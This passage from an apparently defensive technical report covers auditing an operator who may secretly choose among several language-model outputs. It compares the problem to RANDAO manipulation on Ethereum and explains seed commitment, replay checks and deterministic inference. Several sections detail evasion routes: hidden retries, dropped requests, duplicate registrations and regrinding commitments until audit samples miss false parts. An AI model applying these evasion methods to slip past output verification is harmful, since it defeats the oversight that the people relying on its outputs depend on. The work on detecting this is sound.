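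- A trial of the complete test on outputs known to be honest, preferably from the same model on the same service.
- The dates of the audit and a rule for starting again if the operator changes the model, engine or settings.

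## Evidence from public lotteries with known odds

Some blockchains use a lottery to decide who adds the next block of transactions, and a participant can skew the result by choosing among genuine random outcomes. These lotteries show how well an auditor can detect such selection when anyone can calculate the exact honest odds.

### How Ethereum's lottery works

Ethereum, a public blockchain, divides time into 12-second turns, grouped into rounds of 32. In each turn, one participant may publish a block and collect a reward. Participants deposit currency, known as their stake, and a participant with 10% of the total stake has a 10% chance of getting any given turn.

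The draw depends on a running random number called RANDAO. Each published block mixes in a contribution computed from the publisher's secret key and the round number. Nobody else can predict the contribution, but anyone can check it afterwards. The publisher can't change the contribution and can only choose whether to publish the block. Withholding it leaves RANDAO unchanged. The value at the end of a round determines who gets the 32 turns in the round after next.

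A participant who holds the last turn of a round can therefore compare two outcomes and pick one. *Pseudo-MDPs* (Reynouard, 2025) gives an example in which publishing would bring the participant two turns in the later round and withholding would bring five. Withholding forfeits one block's reward but brings three more turns, a net gain of two. A participant who holds the last k turns can publish or withhold each one, which gives up to 2ᵏ outcomes. Earlier turns don't help, because the next honest contribution changes RANDAO unpredictably.

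This is best-of-n selection with n = 2ᵏ, except that most of the candidates cost the participant something and everyone can see the missing blocks. Long runs of turns are rare. A participant with 10% of the stake has no choice in about 90% of rounds, a choice of two outcomes in 9%, and a choice of four or more in 1%, so n averages about 1.13. Since selection can multiply an outcome's probability by at most n, the participant's chance of getting any given turn can't rise above about 11.3%.

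Occasionally the choice is much wider. Wahrstätter (2023), in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, examined a round in which Lido, a staking pool, held the last eight turns and could therefore choose among 256 outcomes. Lido published all eight blocks and received seven turns in the later round. By withholding four of the blocks, it could have received 16 turns, or 12 after subtracting the four it gave up. However, Lido consists of about 30 independent operators, who would have had to collude to do this.

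### The largest possible gain

An outcome with fewer turns is sometimes the better choice, because holding the end of another round allows further selection. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) calculates the best long-run strategy. It assigns a value to each possible run of final turns, and the participant picks the outcome with the highest total of turns gained, minus blocks withheld, plus the value of the new run. The calculation then updates the values from the results and repeats until they stop changing. For a participant with 20% of the stake, holding the last turn of a round is worth an extra 0.90 turns, and holding the last two is worth an extra 1.66.

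The table shows the share of all turns in which the participant publishes a block under this strategy. The last two columns show how long an auditor who only counts those blocks would need to detect the strategy, with a 5% false alarm rate and 95% power.

| Stake | Share under the best strategy | Turns needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001% | 940 million | over 350 years |
| 5% | 5.048% | 2.2 million | 10 months |
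| 10% | 10.19% | 275,000 | 38 days |
| 20% | 20.68% | 38,000 | 5 days |

The number of turns comes from the same normal approximation as for occasional selection. If α is the stake and Δ is the gain in share, then

m ≈ 10.8 · α(1−α) / Δ²

For a 10% stake, this is 10.8 × 0.09 / 0.00188², or about 275,000.

The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the participant's exact stake, that the stake stays constant, that everyone else is honest and that an honest participant never misses a turn. Small errors in these assumptions matter, because an honest participant with 10.19% of the stake would produce the same count as a manipulator with 10%. If a manipulator with 10% also misses 1% of its turns by accident, its share falls by 0.1 percentage points, which cancels about half the gain from manipulation.

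### Looking for withheld blocks

An auditor can detect manipulation much faster by counting missing blocks at the end of rounds. By a rough calculation from the odds of the draw, a participant with 10% of the stake who follows the best strategy withholds its block about 28% of the time when it holds the last turn of a round. Honest participants miss about 1% of their turns. The auditor therefore needs to check only about 15 rounds in which the participant holds the last turn, and accuses it if at least two blocks are missing. Collecting these takes about 150 rounds, or 16 hours, instead of 38 days.

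The public record can also help clear an honest participant. When a participant publishes in the last turn, anyone can compute what withholding would have produced, because the previous RANDAO value is public. With a 10% stake, withholding would have brought at least two more turns about a quarter of the time. A participant who repeatedly passes up such gains isn't following the best strategy for gaining turns.

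Alpturer and Weinberg looked for missing blocks in about 125,000 rounds of Ethereum's record, covering roughly 18 months. On average, participants missed 0.95% of turns. The rate was higher in the first three turns of a round, which Alpturer and Weinberg attribute to participants having less time to react to their assignments. It was also slightly higher in two turns near the three-quarter mark, but did not rise significantly at the end of rounds.

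A participant with 10% of the stake who manipulated at every opportunity would have withheld about 3,500 last blocks and raised the miss rate for last turns from about 1% to 3.7%, which would have been obvious. Smaller-scale manipulation could have been missed, because the check only compared rates on a chart. Even a formal test would need about 110 extra missing blocks for 95% power. A participant with 1% of the stake would have withheld only about 45 blocks, which the test would catch about 37% of the time. A 10% participant who used one opportunity in 80 would have been equally hard to detect. These figures assume that the auditor knows the normal miss rate for last turns exactly, although honest rates vary with position.

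Checking each participant separately would reveal much smaller operations. Over those 18 months, an honest participant with 1% of the stake would miss about 12 last turns, and a manipulating one about 57. But it is hard to know which accounts belong to whom and how reliable each owner normally is. *Is the slot-0 reorg cost fixable?* (2026), a study of 21 months of Ethereum data, could not attribute about a quarter of discarded first-turn blocks to any operator. The network usually discards blocks because they arrive late. One exchange, Upbit, lost 31% of its first-turn blocks, apparently because of a slow setup. A manipulator with 10% of the stake would withhold last blocks at about the same rate, so an auditor should compare each operator's record on last turns with its record on other turns.

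### A lottery in which profitable manipulation is always detectable

In a related lottery called cryptographic self-selection, every profitable manipulation provably leaves statistical evidence. The blockchain Algorand introduced this lottery and has since modified it. In the simplest version, every account combines the current seed with its secret key to produce a random number. The account that broadcasts the lowest number publishes the block, and its number becomes the next seed. A participant whose accounts produce several low numbers can withhold the lowest and broadcast another that improves the participant's chances in the next round.

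*Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection Are Statistically Detectable* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the auditor sees only the sequence of seeds. Honest accounts may be offline or respond too late, so the auditor doesn't know how much stake is active. The composite null hypothesis therefore includes every constant amount of active stake. The theorem covers any participant with less than about 38% of the stake who must broadcast before seeing other accounts' numbers.

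The proof converts the random numbers into scores that are exponentially distributed under honest play. Let the total active stake be 1 and the manipulator's share be α.

1. To escape detection, the winning scores must still follow an exponential distribution. This forces the manipulator's own scores to follow one too. To win more than its fair share, the manipulator needs lower scores than an honest participant, so its score must exceed any value z with probability e^(−(α+ε)z), for some ε above 0.
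2. In some fraction p of rounds, the manipulator has had no influence on the seed. The best it can do then is broadcast its lowest score, which exceeds z with probability e^(−αz).
3. Over all rounds, its score therefore exceeds z with probability at least p·e^(−αz). When z is large enough, this is more than step 1 allows, so the manipulation can't be both profitable and undetectable.

The theorem assumes an endless record and doesn't give the number of rounds a test needs. Suppose a participant with 10% of the stake wins 10.1% of rounds, and p is 90%. The contradiction in step 3 then appears only at scores above about 95, and the chance that such a score wins a given round is about 10⁻⁴¹. Other evidence may appear much sooner. Cai and colleagues show that under one simple strategy, high winning scores tend to precede low ones, whereas honest scores are independent.

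The guarantee also weakens quickly if the amount of active stake varies. If it can vary by a fraction δ either way, the theorem guarantees detection only for gains above 2δ. Alpturer and Weinberg cite a maximum share of 10.15% for a participant with 10% of the stake in this kind of lottery, even if it sees other accounts' numbers first. A variation of just 0.1% either way would raise the detection threshold to 0.2 percentage points, so the theorem would no longer guarantee detection of this 0.15-point gain.

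The result also doesn't apply to every blockchain. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a Bitcoin miner with 38.2% of the network's computing power can profit by withholding blocks in a pattern that looks like ordinary network delay. For RANDAO, Alpturer and Weinberg leave open whether a profitable strategy could produce the same miss rate in every turn. Missing every turn equally often wouldn't be profitable by itself, because it would mean giving up 31 more blocks for each last block withheld, and withholding that last block gains only about two.

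### Larger incentives

Some turns are worth more than others, which can make manipulation more attractive. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) calculates the best strategies when rewards vary. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit a block's publisher can make by choosing and ordering its transactions.

In one of their models, 40% of a missed block's reward passes to the next block. A participant who also holds the next turn therefore loses less by withholding, but the result barely changes. With 10% of the stake, the best strategy earns 10.192% of the rewards, compared with 10.188% without the transfer. In another model, a run of five or more consecutive blocks earns a bonus worth ten blocks. For a participant with 30% of the stake, manipulation raises rewards by just over 10%, compared with 4.8% when all blocks pay the same. With 10%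 of the stake, the gain is about 1.9% with or without the bonus.

Alpturer and colleagues describe their models for consecutive blocks as illustrations and note that systematic profits from such runs are weak on Ethereum today. Longer rounds reduced the gain in every model they tested. A penalty for missed blocks near the end of a round could remove almost all the incentive to manipulate.

A participant may also want just one valuable turn. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a post on work by János Tapolcai, Bence Ladóczki and Ábel Nagy, estimates that a pool with 28% of the stake could raise its chance of getting a chosen turn to 65% by combining withholding with attacks on other participants' blocks. The pool's average share of turns would stay at about 28%, so a test of that share would not detect the attack.

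### What carries over to language models

An auditor of the purchasing agent should also test for whatever outcomes would benefit the operator. On Ethereum, participants have an obvious motive to get more turns, but counting turns doesn't reveal a participant who wants one particular turn. Similarly, a test of average prices could miss an operator who cares only about a few large contracts.

In the lottery, missing blocks provide a record of rejected candidates, which reduces the time needed to catch a 10% participant from 38 days to less than one day. The hospital's auditor has no such record, because the operator can discard a letter without leaving a gap. A trustworthy count of every letter the model generated would give the auditor a similar advantage.

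Selection yields only small gains in these lotteries, but it can shift a model's outputs much further. A lottery participant can select only when it happens to hold the end of a round, and it loses a reward for each block it withholds. An operator who discards a letter loses only the cost of generating it, perhaps two cents, and can draw ten for every order. The larger shift also makes selection on price detectable after three orders.

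If the operator selects as rarely as a lottery participant can, the hospital's auditor is in a much worse position than Ethereum's. Ethereum has 2.6 million turns a year, all on public record. The hospital places 10,000 orders a year, so collecting 275,000 observations would take more than 27 years. The auditor would also need a reference as exact as the lottery's known odds for that whole period, but a change of inference engine or an undeclared setting can shift a model's outputs by more than the lottery participant's gain.

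## Fixing the random draw in advance

Some kinds of selection take more outputs to detect than the hospital will ever receive. Catching an operator that picks from ten candidates on 1% of orders takes 25,000 quotes, and if the criterion depends on a secret key, there may be no efficient test. The hospital can avoid both problems by requiring the operator to generate each letter from a random seed it can't choose. Every order then has one correct letter, which the auditor can check by rerunning the model with the same seed. This pushes the number of candidates, n, towards 1, whatever the operator wanted to select for.

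### One correct letter per order

The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator registers the order by publishing a hash of the full prompt, the model version and the sampling settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that fixes a text without revealing it. An independent log accepts one registration per order.
2. The hospital reveals a random number that it has kept secret until now. The seed is a hash of this number and the registered request.
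3. The operator generates the letter from the seed and returns it before a deadline.
4. The auditor picks some of the released letters at random and replays them.

Solberg computes the seed similarly, by hashing a 256-bit number from the client together with the prompt, the decoding settings and a fingerprint of the weights. The random number for each token is a hash of the seed and the token's position.

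The operator must register the prompt before it learns the hospital's number. Otherwise, it could add a space or rearrange the suppliers' catalogues, and each harmless-looking change would give it another letter to choose from. The operator must also release the letters before it learns which ones the auditor will replay. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows the second rule in a system for checking work by untrusted computers, requiring them to commit to their results before the system draws the positions to audit.

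The hospital could also cheat if it had a copy of the model, by trying many numbers and sending the one that gives the lowest quote. To prevent this, the operator can contribute its own random number to the seed, publishing the number's hash in step 1 and revealing the number in step 3. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also combines numbers from the client and the provider, but the provider draws a new one for each attempt. Song explicitly leaves out of scope a provider that keeps retrying until it likes the result.

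An agent that works in steps can use one seed for the whole run. The operator must also log every search result the agent reads, because swapping a result would be another way to change the letter.

### Replaying a letter

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Most inference engines add random noise to each logit, scaled by the temperature, and pick the token with the highest total. This method, the Gumbel-max trick, picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. A seed determines the noise, so anyone with the same seed and logits gets the same answer. Suppose the temperature is 1, supplier B has a logit of 2.0 and supplier C has 1.5. If the seed produces noise of 0.3 for B and 1.1 for C, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, and the letter names C.

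But different hardware gives slightly different logits. If the two totals had been almost equal, a rounding difference could have changed the supplier and every word after it. An auditor who generated a new letter and compared it with the original would therefore accuse honest operators.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by feeding the released text back into the reference model and checking each token given the released tokens before it. The model can process all positions at once, which takes less compute than generating the text. Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1% of the compute used for the original inference. Karvonen and colleagues cite a speed three to five times that of ordinary generation, which suggests 20% to 33%. On either estimate, replaying a letter takes less compute than generating one reference letter.

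Their score, Token-DiFR, is the gap between the highest total at a position and the released token's total. It is zero if the auditor would have picked the same token. Releasing B in the example would score 0.3. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 chat prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and auditor. One fault they introduced was a wrong seed, which is what a redrawn letter has. The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the faulty system scores higher than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

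| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights reduced to 4 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.505 |
| 30 | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.556 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.769 |

A single 400-token letter should therefore be enough to expose a redraw. But the experiment drew its tokens from many answers, and tokens from one letter may provide less independent evidence. An answer containing only a supplier's name would provide very little.

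The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from different graphics cards. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, the seed and the provider's exact sampling code. Karvonen and colleagues did not test it on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. They propose that the provider record whether each token was an accepted draft token, a replacement, or an extra token added after a fully accepted draft. The auditor would then need both models, and other versions of speculative decoding would need their own checks.

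### Near-ties and exact replay

Tolerance for rounding differences leaves the operator some choice. If an honest run could produce either of two tokens at 2% of the positions in a 400-token letter, those eight positions would allow about 2⁸, or 256, different letters. Many would be near-copies, but some might name another supplier or quote a higher price. Matching the hardware reduces this choice. In the Llama tests on matching hardware, the gap was zero to two decimal places for at least 99% of tokens, which leaves at most about four such positions and 16 letters.

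If outputs were exactly reproducible, the operator would have no choice left. The auditor could then rerun the request in the same software with the recorded seed and check that the output's hash matches the one on the operator's signed receipt. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a similar procedure.

The usual way to do this is with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a 61.5% loss of throughput for an early version of these kernels and about 34% for a later one. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput on a server handling 11 requests fell by 56% when just one of them had to be reproducible.

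Newer methods have less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead. However, *Vosti* (2026) found mismatched logits in both vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode, so an auditor should test exact replay on the operator's own system before treating a mismatch as proof.

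If the hospital doesn't need varied answers, it can require greedy decoding (temperature zero). Each order then has one correct letter, and no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five public Llama services. They warn that a provider could behave honestly at temperature zero and cheat at other temperatures, so the hospital would have to use temperature zero for all its orders, not just test requests.

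### Why a logged seed is not enough

Replaying a log of seeds confirms only that each letter follows from its seed. An operator that chooses its own seeds can try ten, release the most expensive letter and log the seed that produced it, and the replay would still match.

Even if the hospital supplies the random number, the operator can generate the letter, dislike it and report a server error. When the hospital resubmits the order with a new number, the operator gets another candidate. Solberg warns that a server could keep refusing until it receives a favorable number, and suggests that clients count refusals or send a number only after the server has committed to answering. The hospital can also require every retry to use the original number, so that the operator gains nothing by restarting.

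The operator could also register the same order ten times under different names, wait for all ten seeds and keep the registration that gives the best letter.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how little time such retries can take in a related protocol. A provider commits to the intermediate results of a computation, then proves that a random sample of its parts is correct. If the commitment alone determines the sample, a cheating provider can keep changing the commitment until the sample misses the false parts. In a test with GPT-2, two of 25 parts were false, so a random sample of ten should have caught the provider 65% of the time. With retries, the provider avoided detection after three attempts on average, each taking 12.5 milliseconds.

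They propose that an independent registration service accept exactly one commitment per request before the random number exists. The auditor then supplies a fresh number, or both sides use a public source of randomness at a time fixed in advance. The provider must not be able to choose among past values or get a second chance by retrying or using a new session name. Their software doesn't include the registration service, so the hospital would have to arrange one.

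In Lim and Yong's protocol, the provider commits to its answer before the random number appears, because the number is used only to choose what to check. For a seeded letter, the number helps determine the answer, so the operator must commit to the request instead.

### Randomness that outsiders can check

A regulator or a losing supplier may suspect that the hospital and the operator chose the seed together. A verifiable random function, which turns an input into a random-looking output that anyone can check, doesn't fully solve this problem. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same input always gives the same output. Someone who can influence the input can therefore try many in advance and submit the one that gives the output they prefer.

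Their alternative uses a quantum computer. The hash of the latest block on a blockchain determines a set of random quantum circuits. The provider runs the circuits and posts the measurements on the blockchain before a deadline, which is meant to leave too little time to fake the measurements on an ordinary computer. The measurements contain fresh randomness that nobody could have computed beforehand. The verifier rejects any response after the first to the same request, to stop a provider from making several attempts and keeping the best. A session label prevents the reuse of old results.

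The protocol needs quantum hardware, and checking the measurements takes a lot of resources. It also assumes that block publishers are honest, although Yeoh and colleagues acknowledge that block hashes can be biased, a weakness that Ethereum's RANDAO shares. For supply orders, a public random number from a time fixed in advance is more practical, and the rule against several attempts works just as well without a quantum computer.

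### What the operator can still do

If the operator can restart each request up to r times without leaving a record, and each restart brings a new seed, it can choose from up to r + 1 candidates. No outcome can then become more than r + 1 times as likely. For example, two hidden restarts per request could raise supplier A's share of letters from 0.1% to at most 0.3%.

The operator might also drop some requests entirely. This could go unnoticed if the auditor relies on the operator's log and nobody compares it with the hospital's list of orders. If the operator can drop a share d of requests, it would drop only letters that don't name A, so A's share of the remaining letters is at most:

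p / (1 − d)

If the operator drops 10% of requests (d = 10%), A rises from 0.1% to at most 0.11%. To raise A to 1%, the operator would have to drop 90% of requests. If it can both restart and drop requests, A is at most (r + 1)·p/(1 − d).

Dropping requests is much more effective for hiding rare outcomes, since dropping 0.1% of requests could remove every letter that names A. It can also raise prices. If the operator drops the cheapest 10% of quotes, the average rank of the rest rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

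### How many letters to replay

Suppose 1% of released letters are not the ones their seeds should have produced, and replay reliably identifies them. The chance that m randomly chosen letters include none of them is 0.99ᵐ. This falls below 5% at m = 299, so about 300 replays give a 95% chance of finding at least one. In general, the number of replays needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the violation rate.

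Selecting on an order doesn't always produce a violation, because the correct letter may be the operator's favourite. With n equally promising candidates, this happens one time in n. An operator that picks from ten candidates on 1% of orders therefore has a violation rate of 0.9%, and catching it takes 332 replays.

The table compares replay with the best statistical test for a known criterion. Both have a 95% chance of catching the operator, and the statistical test has a 5% false-alarm rate.

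| What the operator does | Orders needed for a statistical test | Orders needed for replay |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher of two quotes on every order | 23 | 5 |
| Picks the highest of ten quotes on every order | 3 | 2 |
| Picks the higher of two quotes on 1% of orders | 325,000 | 598 |
| Picks the highest of ten quotes on 1% of orders | 25,000 | 332 |
| Looks for supplier A among ten candidates on every order | 630 | 333 |

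For supplier A, replay only about halves the number of orders needed. A single mismatch is enough, whereas the count test needs several appearances, but the auditor still has to wait for the operator to find a letter that names A. Only the letters naming A need replaying, and there will be about three among the 333. For a dangerous outcome, such as a letter recommending the wrong dose of a drug, the auditor could replay the letter before anyone acts on it.

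These figures assume that replay never flags an honest letter. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the chance of at least one false flag in 300 replays is 26%. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a false-positive rate of about one in 5,800 letters. Karvonen and colleagues focus on false-positive rates of up to 1%, and at 1%, 300 honest letters could produce three flags. The auditor should therefore rerun any flagged letter on the operator's own type of hardware before making an accusation.

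### Cost, privacy and cooperation

Replay needs far less computing than a statistical test. The rank test uses about 100 reference letters per order, or 2.5 million for 25,000 orders, while replaying 332 letters takes less computing than generating 332. If the operator has declared best-of-four, the auditor must also generate the three unreleased candidates, using seeds derived from the same registered request.

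Replay requires much more cooperation from the operator than a statistical test, which needs only the operator's outputs, prompts and settings. For replay, the operator must also register requests, accept outside randomness, disclose its sampling code and keep its system reproducible. If it refuses, the auditor can use only the statistical tests.

Both methods give the auditor access to the hospital's orders and the operator's hidden instructions. Song notes that the customer of a closed model normally doesn't have the weights, the seed or the full text the model received, so the customer would need a trusted auditor to do the replay.

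A cryptographic proof can replace replay by showing that a text follows from a particular model and seed. Solberg's system can do this for a 32-billion-parameter model at 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The operator also has to serve a special integer version of the model, whose most likely token matched the standard version's only 86.3% of the time in one test.

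The proofs also reveal some of the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all the weights, which would take the hospital just under two years at 10,000 orders a year.

Song's proofs hide the weights and work with ordinary serving software. But by default they guarantee only that fewer than half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule, so an operator could still break it on more than enough tokens to change the supplier's name.
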